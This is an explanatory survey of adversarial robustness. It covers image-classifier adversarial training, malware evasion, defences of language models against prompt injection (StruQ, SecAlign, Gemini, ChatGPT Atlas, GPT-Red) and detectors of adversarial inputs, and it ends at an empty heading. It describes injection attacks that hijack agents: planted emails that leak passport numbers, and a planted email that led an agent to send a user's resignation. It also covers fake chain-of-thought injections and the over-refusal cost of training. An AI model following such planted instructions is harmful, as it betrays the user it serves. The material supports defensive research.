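| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Normal training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| | Madry and colleagues (2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| | TRADES (2019) | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| | Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Normal training (ResNet-50) | 76.52% | 0.00% |
| | MixedNUTS (2024) | 81.48% | 58.50% |
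| | MIMIR (2023) | 78.62% | 59.68% |

The last entry for each set of images is the highest in the current RobustBench tables, though better results may exist elsewhere. MIMIR, by Xu and colleagues, is a large vision transformer, a type of network that processes an image as a grid of patches. The leaderboard has changed little since 2024. Bunzel found no newer model on it in July 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists the model by Bartoldson and colleagues first on CIFAR-10.

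Bartoldson and colleagues used far more data and computing power than CIFAR-10 normally requires. The data set has only 50,000 training images, so they used an image generator to make 300 million more and trained on one real image for every seven synthetic ones. Training the best model took 500 million samples and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Their work also shows that earlier teams had used their computing power inefficiently. With the same amount of computation as the previous record holder, a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million reached 71.59%, about a percentage point higher, because it trained on more images.

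Bunzel reports a score of 75.28% on CIFAR-10 for MeanSparse, a method that adjusts a robust network after training. That score would rank first, but the RobustBench tables list the same model at 73.10%. MeanSparse models on three other leaderboards also score about 2.5 to 3 points lower in the tables than in Bunzel's data. A later, stronger attack on the method would explain these differences.

In the ImageNet rows, MIMIR beats the normally trained model on clean images too, but it is a much larger and newer network, so its lead doesn't show that robustness can be gained without losing clean accuracy. Bunzel compared each of 30 robust ImageNet models with a normally trained model of the same architecture and found that clean accuracy was 8.5 points lower on average in the robust models. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) offers a more direct comparison, because the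 same team trained three networks both ways. The normally trained versions reached clean accuracies of 80.36%, 81.71% and 82.65%, between 7.7 and 8.9 points above the figures that RobustBench lists for the robust versions.

For CIFAR-10, Bunzel puts the mean loss at 7.6 points under the 8/255 budget and 3.5 under the weaker Euclidean budget of 0.5. About half of these comparisons use a similar architecture because no one had published a figure for the exact one. On CIFAR-100, the mean loss is 17.5 points, or 14.0 counting only exact matches.

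Greater scale alone is unlikely to close the gap between clean and robust accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of data and fitted curves to the results. The curves level off at about 90% robust accuracy. Reaching that level would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, which they estimate would take 25,000 top-end processors 3,000 years.

The limit may come from the test itself. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the best network. The people classified about 64% of them correctly on average. Assuming they would classify all the other test images correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling. The team judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had left no clear sign of the original object or had made the picture look like something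 else. Without these images, the network's accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimated human accuracy rises to 96.46%.

The result comes from only three raters, all from the team that built the network and so with a stake in the outcome. It still casts doubt on the budget's assumption that a change of 8/255 never alters what a picture shows. For some of these small images it apparently does, and a classifier that then changes its answer has not made a mistake.

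### Overfitting to a weak attack

The effectiveness of adversarial training depends on the attack used during training. The fast gradient sign method generates one altered version of each image. For a linear classifier this is the worst version, but for a deep network it is a guess based on the slope of the loss at the original image. The network can therefore reduce its training loss either by becoming robust or by changing the loss near each training image so that the slope points to a harmless change. In the second case, the damaging changes still exist, and an attack that takes several steps can find them.

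*Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) reports that training on one-step attacks could go well for some time before robust accuracy against PGD collapsed to almost zero within a single pass through the data. Accuracy against the one-step attack stayed high, so a defender who tested only with that attack would not detect the failure.

A one-step attack can be good enough for adversarial training if the defender uses it carefully. Wong and colleagues started each attack from a random point and checked the model against PGD during training so that they could stop before its robustness collapsed. Their CIFAR-10 model has a robust accuracy of 43.21% under AutoAttack, almost the same as the 44.04% of Madry and colleagues' model, even though it is a smaller network and took far less computation to train.

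Larger networks may need stronger attacks during training. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* used one-step attacks on ImageNet, and the largest of its three networks did worse than the medium one against the first attack in AutoAttack. After retraining with two-step attacks, the largest network reached 47.60% robust accuracy, compared with the medium network's 45.24%.

*Does simple trump complex?* (2025) warns that training on examples from one attack can overfit the model to that type of attack. A stronger test often lowers the measured robust accuracy, even for sound defences. For example, Rice and colleagues reported 58% for a model that scores 53.42% under AutoAttack.

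### Attacks the defender did not simulate

The figures so far come from tests that used the same kind of change as training, and usually the same budget. A real attacker may attack differently, so the case for a proactive defence depends heavily on whether robustness carries over to attacks the defender did not simulate.

The linear example shows that training against one attack can fail to protect against another. Suppose that a new attacker can change the features by at most 1.5 in total, but can apply the whole change to one feature. The strong-feature classifier, which survived the first attack, now fails because the attacker can lower the strong feature from 1 to −0.5. The score of the classifier that uses all 21 features drops only from 3 to 1.5, so its label stays the same. Similarly, a spammer could evade a filter that relied on a single word by disguising that word. Training against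 many small changes favours a few strong features, which leaves the classifier vulnerable to one large change that it could withstand if its weight were spread across many features.

Tramèr and Boneh found the same conflict in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019). They proved for a simple statistical model that increasing robustness to one kind of change must reduce robustness to another. In their experiments, networks trained on several kinds of attack at once were less robust to each than networks trained on that kind alone. A defender can therefore add more attacks to the training, but should expect some loss of robustness to each.

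In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) built attacks that most defenders would not have prepared for, such as fog and snow patterns with details chosen to cause errors. They concluded that adversarial training against one or several kinds of distortion does not make a classifier robust to unforeseen ones.

Results are more mixed for ordinary image corruption. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 models on 1,000 images with heavy simulated fog. The normally trained model got 74.4% right, while three adversarially trained ones got 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. A likely reason is that adversarial training makes a network rely less on fine detail, which small pixel changes can easily alter, and more on broad shapes and contrast, which fog washes out.

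The robust models usually do better when accuracy is averaged over many types of corruption. On CIFAR-10, the normally trained model classifies 73.46% of corrupted images correctly. Three models trained under the maximum norm get between 76.78% and 82.82%, and the Euclidean-norm counterpart of the best of these gets 88.23%. But on ImageNet, one adversarially trained network gets 36.09%, against 39.48% for a normally trained one. No attacker chooses these corruptions to cause errors, so they are an easier test than a new attack. Even on this test, the benefit depends on the type of corruption and the norm used in training.

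Adversarial training can also account for uncertainty about the attacker. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, argue that standard adversarial training prepares for a single worst-case attacker. They replace this attacker with a probability distribution over attacks, for example by randomly varying PGD's settings or mixing PGD with other methods. They report that their models resisted types of attack absent from training. However, a defender still has to choose the distribution, and the result does not show that robustness would extend to every attack outside it.

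### Malware

A simulated malware attack matters only if the altered program still does its damage. Many training methods ignore this and change the program's feature values directly. For example, if a detector records which commands a program contains, such a method might mark the harmful command as absent. Training on that example may reduce accuracy without any benefit.

The restrictions attackers face in practice can also help the defender. An attacker can usually add commands that never run but cannot freely remove the ones the program needs. If the detector is linear and a high score means malware, adding a command lowers the score only if that command has a negative weight, which marks it as a sign of innocence. Adding commands therefore cannot evade a detector with no negative weights, but such a detector also cannot use signs of innocence to clear legitimate programs, which may raise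 its false positive rate. Biggio and Roli point out that adding code that never runs is also ineffective against a detector that monitors the program's behaviour as it runs.

In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong and colleagues (2019) tested whether simplified attacks on features are good enough for training. They trained detectors of malicious PDF files on such attacks, then attacked the detectors with altered files that still worked. The training helped detectors that examined a file's content but had limited effect on those that examined its structure.

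They then identified "conserved" features, which an attacker cannot change without breaking the malicious function, and prevented the simulated attacker from changing them. This made both kinds of detector significantly more robust. Training on the simplified attacks also protected against a wider variety of real attacks than training on a single realistic one. An inexact simulation can therefore be useful if it correctly represents what the attacker cannot change.

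*On the Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi et al., 2023) also found mixed results across text classification, malware detection and the detection of botnets (networks of hijacked computers). Training on unrealistic examples worked as well as training on realistic ones in some cases, but brought only a limited improvement in others. Unrealistic examples are easier to generate, but a defender who trains on them should test the model against at least some attacks that work on real files before relying on it.

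## Adversarial training of language models

Adversarial training of an image classifier searches for attacks within the budget ε. Text has no such limit, so developers of language models need another source of realistic attacks. They have used fixed collections of simulated attacks, disturbances to the model's internal activations, and attacks that another program searches for or learns to write.

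The defender also has to supply the right answer for the model to learn. An altered picture of a cat keeps the label "cat", but a language model replies in free text. For a prompt injection, the obvious target is the reply the model would have given without the injected instruction. For a jailbreak, it is a refusal or a safe answer. Because jailbreaks often resemble harmless requests, training against them can also teach the model to refuse harmless ones.

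### Fixed collections of attacks

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) compares language models, which receive instructions and data through a single channel, to early payphones, which signalled the end of a call with a tone on the same line as the voice. Callers could make free calls by playing that tone into the handset, until the telephone system separated signals from speech.

StruQ separates the developer's prompt from outside data in the input. A front end marks the boundary with reserved symbols and filters imitations of them out of the data. The model still reads everything as one sequence, so it has to learn what the boundary means. It is trained on a mix of normal examples and examples with an extra instruction in the data, where the correct reply answers the prompt and ignores the extra instruction.

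After this training, every hand-written attack technique the team tried succeeded less than 2% of the time. Automated attacks, none of which had appeared in training, succeeded more often. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), in which a language model writes and refines the attack, fell from 97% success to 9% on a Llama model. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which uses the model's gradients to choose the wording, fell only from 97% to 58%.

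SecAlign, a later method from an overlapping group, trains on a good and a bad reply to each attacked input x. Suppose the prompt asks for a recipe, and the data contains the word "omelette" followed by a question about the origins of yoga. The preferred reply, y⁺, is the recipe, and the rejected reply, y⁻, is the answer about yoga. Training minimises

−log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)] ).

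Here π is the probability of a reply under the model in training, π₀ is its probability under the model before training, σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls as training makes the recipe more likely and the yoga answer less likely than they were at the start.

*SecAlign* reported almost no loss of usefulness, but *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) found a large loss in agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. SecAlign training cut the share of tasks that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model completed in AgentDojo, a test of such agents, from 59.8% to 6.2%. SecAlign had put every simulated injection at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whichever instruction came last, which is the user's request when an agent starts work.

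Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the injections at the beginning of the data. It also uses example replies that the model itself generated before training, whereas SecAlign used replies from an outdated model. The Llama model completed 15.5% of the tasks with either change alone and 84.5% with both. Only this model improved on its original score, which was 59.8%, while three others lost between 1.0 and 2.1 points.

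Meta-SecAlign was trained on simple examples. On AlpacaFarm, a set of simple text tasks, it reduced the success rate of fixed injections from 95.7% to 0.5%, but the rate was 47.1% when GCG searched for wording that would work against the trained model. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the model is also vulnerable to attackers trained by reinforcement learning and to searches like those in Nasr and colleagues' 2025 test of twelve defences.

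### Disturbing the model's activations

Latent adversarial training avoids the need to write attacks. A language model converts text into lists of numbers, called activations, and computes its reply from them. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) treats the model as a function f that turns the text x into activations, followed by a function g that turns the activations into a reply. Each training example pairs a request with a harmless reply and a harmful one. Projected gradient descent, the attack used on images, searches for a disturbance δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε that pushes g(f(x)+δ) towards the harmful reply. Training then adjusts the parameters so that the model gives the harmless reply despite the disturbance. A separate set of ordinary requests helps to preserve normal behaviour.

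This method restores the budget and the usable gradients that text lacks, and the defender does not have to guess an attacker's wording. There is some evidence that the protection carries over to text. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) cites Xhonneux and colleagues, who used a related method that perturbs the numerical form of the input and found that the robustness could transfer to written attacks.

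The budget ε no longer has a clear meaning. Some perturbations within it may not match any text that anyone could write, and training against them could make the model less useful without any benefit. A real attack may also move the activations further than the budget allows, so a defender still has to test the model with written attacks.

### Attacks found by search: Gemini

Shi and colleagues, a team at Google DeepMind, studied attackers who plant an instruction in an email or calendar entry so that Gemini sends the user's private information to them. The attacker has to write the text a without knowing the user's request u or the private data d. The aim is therefore to find

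max over a of the average, over u and d, of S(M(u, d, a), d),

where M is the model and S is 1 if the model sends out d in the correct format and 0 otherwise. In an image attack the maximum comes inside the average, because each picture gets its own alteration. Here one text has to work in many conversations.

To build its training data, the team first created varied conversations involving tools and fictional private data. It then used three search methods to find successful attacks, and generated thousands more from those. To obtain correct replies, it added a warning about private information to the attacked inputs and kept the replies in which the model ignored the attack and did what the user had asked. Google used this data, along with reinforcement learning, to develop Gemini 2.5.

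In a set of 1,799 prompts, attacks optimised against Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on that model and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. The team then repeated the search against Gemini 2.5 itself. The table gives the success rates when the target was a passport number. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

| Search method | Email: Gemini 2.0 | Email: Gemini 2.5 | Calendar: Gemini 2.0 | Calendar: Gemini 2.5 |
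|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Beam Search produces random-looking text, and training almost eliminated its successes. TAP and Actor Critic, which produce natural language, remained effective. Shi and colleagues think Gemini 2.5's greater general ability probably explains part of this difference, since they had found that models better at following instructions can be easier to attack.

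Adding the warning to Gemini 2.5's input reduced TAP's success rate in the calendar test from 94.6% to 6.2%. The warning alone had reduced the rate to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, so most of the protection in this test came from the warning. However, the warning may be impractical in a product because users sometimes want the model to share private information. These tests also used the same search methods that had produced the training attacks, and Shi and colleagues say that any protection against unknown attacks is impossible to quantify.

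### A trained attacker: ChatGPT Atlas

A search method starts again with each new target, but an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning can carry skills from one attack to the next. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model that OpenAI trained this way. The model learned from its successes and failures in writing injections against the agent in ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser. The agent can click, type and read pages for the user.

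Before settling on an attack, the attacker can send a draft to a simulator. The simulator runs the agent as if it had encountered the injection, then returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, which is much more informative than a pass or fail. The attacker can then revise the draft and try again several times. OpenAI does not show this record to outside users, so it expects its own attacker to have an advantage over theirs.

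Reinforcement learning suits attacks whose outcome becomes clear only after many steps. OpenAI reports that its attacker could steer the agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or hundreds of steps. In one demonstration, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive.

When OpenAI's own attacker discovers a new class of attack, the company trains an updated agent on examples of it, giving priority to attacks that currently succeed. By December 2025 it had released one such agent to all Atlas users. OpenAI also uses records of successful attacks to improve monitoring, the model's standing instructions and other safeguards. This process is proactive when OpenAI's attacker supplies the attacks, and reactive when OpenAI adds techniques it has seen outsiders use.

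The post explains the method but gives no success rates from before and after the update, so it doesn't show how much the method helped. OpenAI considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

### GPT-Red: training attacker and defenders together

One obstacle to training a general attacker is deciding when it has won. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an earlier OpenAI project, points out that an injection can aim at almost any unwanted behaviour, so no single grader covers them all. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, give each training scenario its own goal and its own test of success. They train the attacker and several defenders together, in a process called self-play:

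1. Choose a task, such as browsing the web or editing code, and a defender to perform it.
2. Choose where the attack will go, such as one email or web page, and what it must achieve.
3. Let the attacker draft attacks, try them on the defender and revise them.
4. Check that the final attack obeys the rules, and give no reward if it does not.
5. Insert the attack into the task and let the defender continue.
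6. Reward the attacker for achieving its goal, and the defender for resisting and completing the original task.
7. Update both models.

The rules limit the attacker to material that an outsider could plausibly control, usually one tool response or a few unprotected files. The attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks when it had only one defender. Several defenders with different weaknesses gave it an incentive to vary its methods.

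In a controlled experiment, Wallace and colleagues trained small defenders against different attackers. The defender that faced a self-play attacker improved fastest and ended up more robust than those that faced fixed attackers, including one that could test its drafts. This is better evidence for self-play than a comparison between successive GPT models, which differ in many other ways.

OpenAI built GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, with about as much computing power as it uses for the reinforcement-learning stage of its recent main models. It then used the finished model to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6. Earlier versions of GPT-Red had contributed to previous models, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper and GPT-5.3 according to the accompanying post, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026).

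GPT-Red outperformed human testers when OpenAI repeated the set-up of a 2025 competition in which people had tried to plant injections, with GPT-5.1 as the target. It succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the humans. Some of this lead came from the chance to practise on the target. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the humans with a single attempt and did much better when it could query the target. Wallace and colleagues add that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not.

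The figures for the defence vary much more. Some concern direct injections, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions. One class, the "fake chain of thought", imitates the notes a model makes while reasoning, so that the model treats the attacker's text as its own conclusions. The table combines results from Wallace and colleagues, OpenAI's post and MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026), which reports figures that OpenAI supplied.

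| Attacks | Success against an earlier model | Success against GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | No single figure | 0.05% |
| Fake chain of thought | Over 95% (GPT-5.1) | Under 10% |
| Some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks | Over 90% (GPT-5) | Under 23% |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the competition's scenarios | Higher for every earlier model tested | Under 4% |
| Strong attacks, data sets and a type of task kept out of training | No single figure | 11% to just under 50% |

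OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 failed six times less often on its hardest direct-injection benchmark than its best model of four months earlier.

### What the GPT-Red figures measure

All of these figures come from OpenAI, and the best of them measure resistance to the attacker that supplied the training data. Such tests can be misleading, as they were for image classifiers trained on one-step attacks. The 0.05% figure shows that GPT-5.6 learned to resist GPT-Red's direct injections, but not how often it would fail against a different attacker.

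The figure of under 4% comes from a harder test, because GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and revise its attacks in scenarios absent from training. The figure also excludes the safeguards that OpenAI places around the model, so attacks on the finished product should succeed less often. It is much lower than TAP's 94.6% against Gemini 2.5, but the attackers and tasks were different, so the difference does not show which model is more robust.

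GPT-Red had also trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. A more demanding test would be to continue its training against GPT-5.6 and measure the success rate again. OpenAI expects more robust models to produce stronger attackers, which suggests the rate would rise.

Even a low success rate per attempt can give an attacker a high chance of succeeding at least once over repeated attempts. If each attempt has a 4% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 25 attempts has about a 64% chance of at least one success.

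GPT-5.6 resisted all the human attacks in a data set from the competition, after the researchers corrected one grading error. However, those attacks were a fixed set that nobody revised against GPT-5.6. Results for GPT-5, from before OpenAI adopted this training, show how little a fixed test can reveal. Chen and colleagues at Meta and the University of California, Berkeley, found that injections against GPT-5 succeeded 0.2% of the time in AgentDojo but 52.6% of the time in SEP, a test of simpler text tasks. Some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks later succeeded against GPT-5 more than 90% of the time.

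GPT-Red has had less training in jailbreaks and in attacks that use images or extend over several turns of conversation. MIT Technology Review notes that human attackers would have little trouble with a long conversation.

A company that discovers an attack internally may have little time to train against it before outsiders can use it. OpenAI maintains that GPT-Red was the first to find the fake chain of thought attack, but researchers outside the company devised a very similar one at around the same time, as part of a competition entry.

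### Usefulness and over-refusal

A test of general ability can miss serious damage to a model's usefulness. SecAlign training reduced the Llama model's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, only from 86.3% to 85.8%, but it reduced the model's success rate on AgentDojo tasks from 59.8% to 6.2%. There is better evidence that Meta-SecAlign preserves usefulness, since the same Llama model lost at most 2.7 points on any of eight tests after that training, including two tests of agent tasks.

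A model trained to ignore instructions in data might also mishandle harmless text that contains instructions. Chen and colleagues asked models to rephrase commands without carrying them out. The Meta-SecAlign model did this correctly 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the original Llama model, so the training helped in this case.

Shi and colleagues report no noticeable loss of ability in Gemini 2.5. They cite its score of 1392 on LMArena, a public leaderboard, which matched other top models when it launched. The score suggests that general quality held up, but SecAlign's results show why it cannot replace testing agents as they carry out tasks.

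OpenAI says that GPT-5.6's normal capabilities were unaffected and that the company tested specifically for over-refusal, the tendency to reject legitimate requests. Self-play should discourage over-refusal, because the defender earns its reward by both finishing the user's task and resisting the attack. But neither OpenAI's post nor the paper by Wallace and colleagues gives an over-refusal rate, so outsiders cannot judge how much usefulness, if any, the model lost as it became more robust.

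## Detecting and rejecting suspicious inputs

Adversarial training is meant to make a model answer correctly on every attacked input. Screening has a less demanding goal, because the system may also decline to answer. Many researchers expected detection to be easier and turned to it when their attempts to build robust classifiers failed.

### The reject option

An ordinary classifier has to put every input into one of its classes, but a classifier with a reject option can also return ⊥, meaning no label. In the simplest version, the system returns ⊥ whenever the suspicion score s(x) is above its threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also rejects more legitimate inputs.

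Robust accuracy needs a new definition for a system that can reject inputs. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, counts an input as a success if the system labels the original correctly and, for every permitted change, either labels the altered version correctly or rejects it. Rejecting the original counts as an error, since otherwise a system that rejected everything would look perfectly robust.

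The defender still has to decide what to do with a rejected input. A chatbot can refuse the request. A mail service can hold a message for a person to review, and Biggio and Roli suggest asking for human help when a system meets something unlike its training data. A system can also switch to a safer fallback, such as using a slower and more accurate classifier or, for a robot, stopping. Some systems have no good fallback. A self-driving car that rejects its image of a stop sign still has to decide whether to brake. Rejections may also be enough for an attacker who only wants to disrupt a service. Tramèr's definition counts the rejection as a success for the defender in both cases.

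### Signals of an attack

One sign of a suspicious input is its distance from the training data. A classifier assigns a label to every possible input, including inputs that resemble nothing it was trained on. Biggio and Roli explain that the labels of such inputs hardly affect the training loss, so they are more or less arbitrary and an attacker can exploit them. They tested a remedy on the vision system of iCub, a humanoid robot that had learned to recognise 28 objects. A deep network turned each image into a list of features, and a support vector machine, a classifier that draws boundaries between classes of training examples, chose the label. Their version of the support vector machine encloses each class and rejects any image whose features lie too far from the training examples.

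The enclosure stopped attacks that made small changes, but it also caused some extra errors on normal images. It failed against larger changes, which made the features of the attacked image indistinguishable from those of the class the attacker was aiming for, although the picture still looked nothing like that class. No screen that relies on the same features can tell such an image from a genuine member of the class, so the defender would have to retrain the network that computes them.

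A second signal is disagreement. Feature squeezing, described earlier, compares the model's output on an image with its output on a simplified copy. If T is the simplification, the score is

s(x) = ‖f(x) − f(T(x))‖,

where f(x) here stands for the model's list of class probabilities. If the model gives "dog" a probability of 90% on the original and 20% on a copy with fewer colours, something fragile was supporting the answer. The weakness is that an attacker who knows T can search for a change that survives it.

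The defender can also generate attacks on the model and train a separate network, called a detector, to distinguish them from normal inputs. The detector learns whatever separates the two sets, which may be a pattern that one attack program produces and another does not.

With text, a screen can measure how improbable the wording is. A language model gives each word w a probability based on the words before it, and the score is the average surprise over the n words:

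s(x) = −(1/n) · Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁).

Automated searches such as GCG tend to produce strings of unrelated fragments, which have high perplexity. Attacks in fluent prose, like those TAP generates, would pass a perplexity filter. Program code, rare languages and typing errors could all cause false alarms.

A service can also detect attacks from a series of inputs. A black-box attacker learns about the model by submitting many slightly different versions of one input, so the service can record each account's recent queries and flag an account that sends a run of near-copies. This can stop an attacker who has not yet found a working attack, but not one who prepares the attack on a substitute model and submits it once. An attacker with many accounts can also spread the queries among them to avoid detection.

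### Why most alarms are false

Attacks are usually rare, so even an accurate screen can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 inputs, of which 100 are attacks, and its screen catches 95% of attacks with a false positive rate of 0.5%. The screen would flag 95 attacks and about 5,000 legitimate inputs.

| | Attacks | Legitimate inputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | about 5,000 | about 5,095 |
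| Passed | 5 | about 994,900 | about 994,905 |

Only 95 of about 5,095 alarms are real, or 1.9%. In general, if π is the share of inputs that are attacks, d the share of attacks caught and q the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

πd / (πd + (1−π)q).

Catching the remaining five attacks would barely change this figure, because most of the alarms are false. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

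The number of alarms determines which response is practical. If a reviewer needs two minutes per alarm, reviewing 5,095 alarms takes 170 hours, nearly all of them spent on innocent users. Refusing every flagged input needs no reviewers but turns away about 5,000 legitimate requests.

A second screen on the flagged inputs can remove most of the false alarms if it makes different mistakes from the first. With the same error rates and fully independent errors, it would keep about 90 of the 95 attacks and only 25 of the 5,000 false alarms, so 78% of the remaining alarms would be real. If both screens misclassify the same inputs, the second adds little.

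### The ten-detector test

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten methods of detecting adversarial images that seven papers had proposed in the previous year. Three of the methods used a second neural network or an extra "attack" class. Three used principal component analysis, which expresses an image as a sum of patterns ordered by how much they vary across the data. Two used other statistical tests, one checked whether the answer changed when parts of the network were randomly switched off, and one blurred the image before classifying it.

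Carlini and Wagner attacked each detector at up to three levels of knowledge. The first attacker did not know that the detector existed, the second knew everything about it, and the third knew its type and how the defender had trained it, but not its parameters. Their basic attack looks for an image x′ that minimises

‖x′−x‖² + c·ℓ(x′),

where ℓ falls as the model becomes surer of the wrong class and c sets the balance between a small change and a successful one.

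Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their inventors had believed, even against the first attacker, who did not try to evade detection. One detector, which read the inner layers of the classifier, had caught 99% of the simple attacks its inventors tried. Against the stronger attack, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of normal images, or about 280,000 false alarms per million normal images.

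All ten detectors failed against the attacker with full knowledge. To beat a separately trained detector, Carlini and Wagner merged it with the classifier into a single classifier with an additional class for "attack". The score for this class was the highest ordinary class score multiplied by one plus the detector's output. If the highest ordinary score is 10, a detector output of 0.2 gives the attack class a score of 12, and the image is rejected. An output of −0.2 gives it a score of 8, and the image passes. This reduced the problem of fooling both networks to the familiar one of fooling a single classifier. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the attack worked every time, and the average change to the image grew only from 2.05 to 2.31 in Euclidean distance.

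Some detectors relied on a quirk of the data. One that used principal components worked well on MNIST, where the digits are centred and the border pixels are almost always exactly zero, because it detected the slight changes that typical attacks made to those pixels. An attacker could evade it by leaving the border unchanged. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, which have no such border, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between normal and attacked images.

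Measuring an input's distance from the training data was no better at detecting attacks on photographs. One detector estimated how typical an image's features were of the class the model had assigned to it. On CIFAR-10, the attacked image scored as *more* typical than the original in 80% of cases.

The detector based on random switching held up best, but its case shows that one failed attack does not prove a detector secure. It still caught 60% of the attacked images in Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack. They traced the failure to an objective that their search handled badly, and rewrote it to fool many randomly altered copies of the network at once. The new attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 it needed a change about five times larger than before, but people still could not see it.

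Hiding the detectors' parameters gave little protection. For example, attackers who trained their own copy of the detector with an extra "attack" class, using different data, succeeded 98% of the time.

The detectors failed because they had learned to recognise features of particular attacks. Carlini and Wagner found no property that all adversarial examples share and normal images lack, and a detector that is itself a neural network has the same weakness as the classifier it protects. They advised researchers to report how many attacks a detector catches at a false positive rate of 1%. The base-rate calculation suggests that even 1% is too high for a busy service.

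### Tramèr's reduction

Broken detectors do not prove that the next one will break. Tramèr found a more general reason for doubt by showing how to turn any robust detector into a robust classifier. If a detector has a given robust accuracy against changes of size up to ε, there is a classifier without a reject option that has at least the same robust accuracy up to ε/2. It treats an input x̂, which may be an attack, as follows:

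1. Run the detector on x̂. If the detector gives a label, return that label.
2. If the detector rejects x̂, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it does not reject, and return the label of that input.
3. If there is no such input, guess.

Suppose the detector is robust up to ε on an original image x, and an attacker moves x by at most ε/2 to x̂. If the detector labels x̂ in step 1, the label is correct, because x̂ is within ε of x. In step 2, every candidate is within ε/2 of x̂ and therefore within ε of x. The detector either rejects each candidate or labels it correctly, so the search cannot return a wrong label. The search always returns a label, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector labels it correctly.

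The same relation holds for codes that protect messages against noise. If a sender transmits each bit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits because the three no longer match. A majority vote can correct only one flipped bit, because two flips turn 000 into 011, which the vote would decode as 111.

The theorem gives a quick way to check claims that detection is easy. Tramèr took 14 published detectors and compared the classifiers they implied with the best robust classifiers of the time. For 12 of them, the implied classifier was far better than any that existed, though none of the 12 papers had claimed a breakthrough in classification. The claimed robust accuracy of one CIFAR-10 detector was at least 75% against Euclidean changes of up to 2.9. This implies a classifier with the same accuracy at 1.45, where the best existing classifier had 30%. The results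 claimed for feature squeezing on ImageNet implied a classifier with at least 67% robust accuracy at a distance where the best existing one had 54%.

Either these detectors contained an unnoticed breakthrough or their tests were too weak. Tramèr considers the second more likely, because most of the tests used a fixed set of attacks that were not adapted to the detector. A more recent detector was tested against adaptive attacks, but its claimed robustness on MNIST covered changes larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of another class. An attacker allowed changes that large can often turn one digit into another, so the attack used in the test must have been poor.

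The same check works with newer classifiers. Anyone who claims a robust accuracy above 73.71% for a CIFAR-10 detector at 16/255 is implicitly claiming to beat the RobustBench record for classifiers at 8/255.

The theorem does not provide a practical classifier, because Step 2 searches every image within ε/2, and for a deep network nobody can do this search reliably in a reasonable time. A fast detector might therefore exist where no fast classifier does, without contradicting the theorem. Tramèr doubts that this explains the published claims, because robust classifiers seem to lack data more than computing power. Adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images and still do much worse on new ones, and the constructed classifier needs no more training data than the detector did. The later record by Bartoldson and colleagues fits this only partly, because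 they gained from more computation as well as more images. However, they used that computation for training, while Tramèr's construction uses it on each input.

Results with mathematical guarantees closely match the theorem. On CIFAR-10, one certified classifier has a guaranteed accuracy of 39% at 4/255 and 33% at 8/255, while a certified detector reaches 37% at 8/255 and 32% at 16/255. Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields an equally slow detector robust at ε, although the detector rejects some normal inputs. A reject option thus protects against changes about twice as large, which is useful but far less than the early detection papers promised.

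### Constitutional Classifiers

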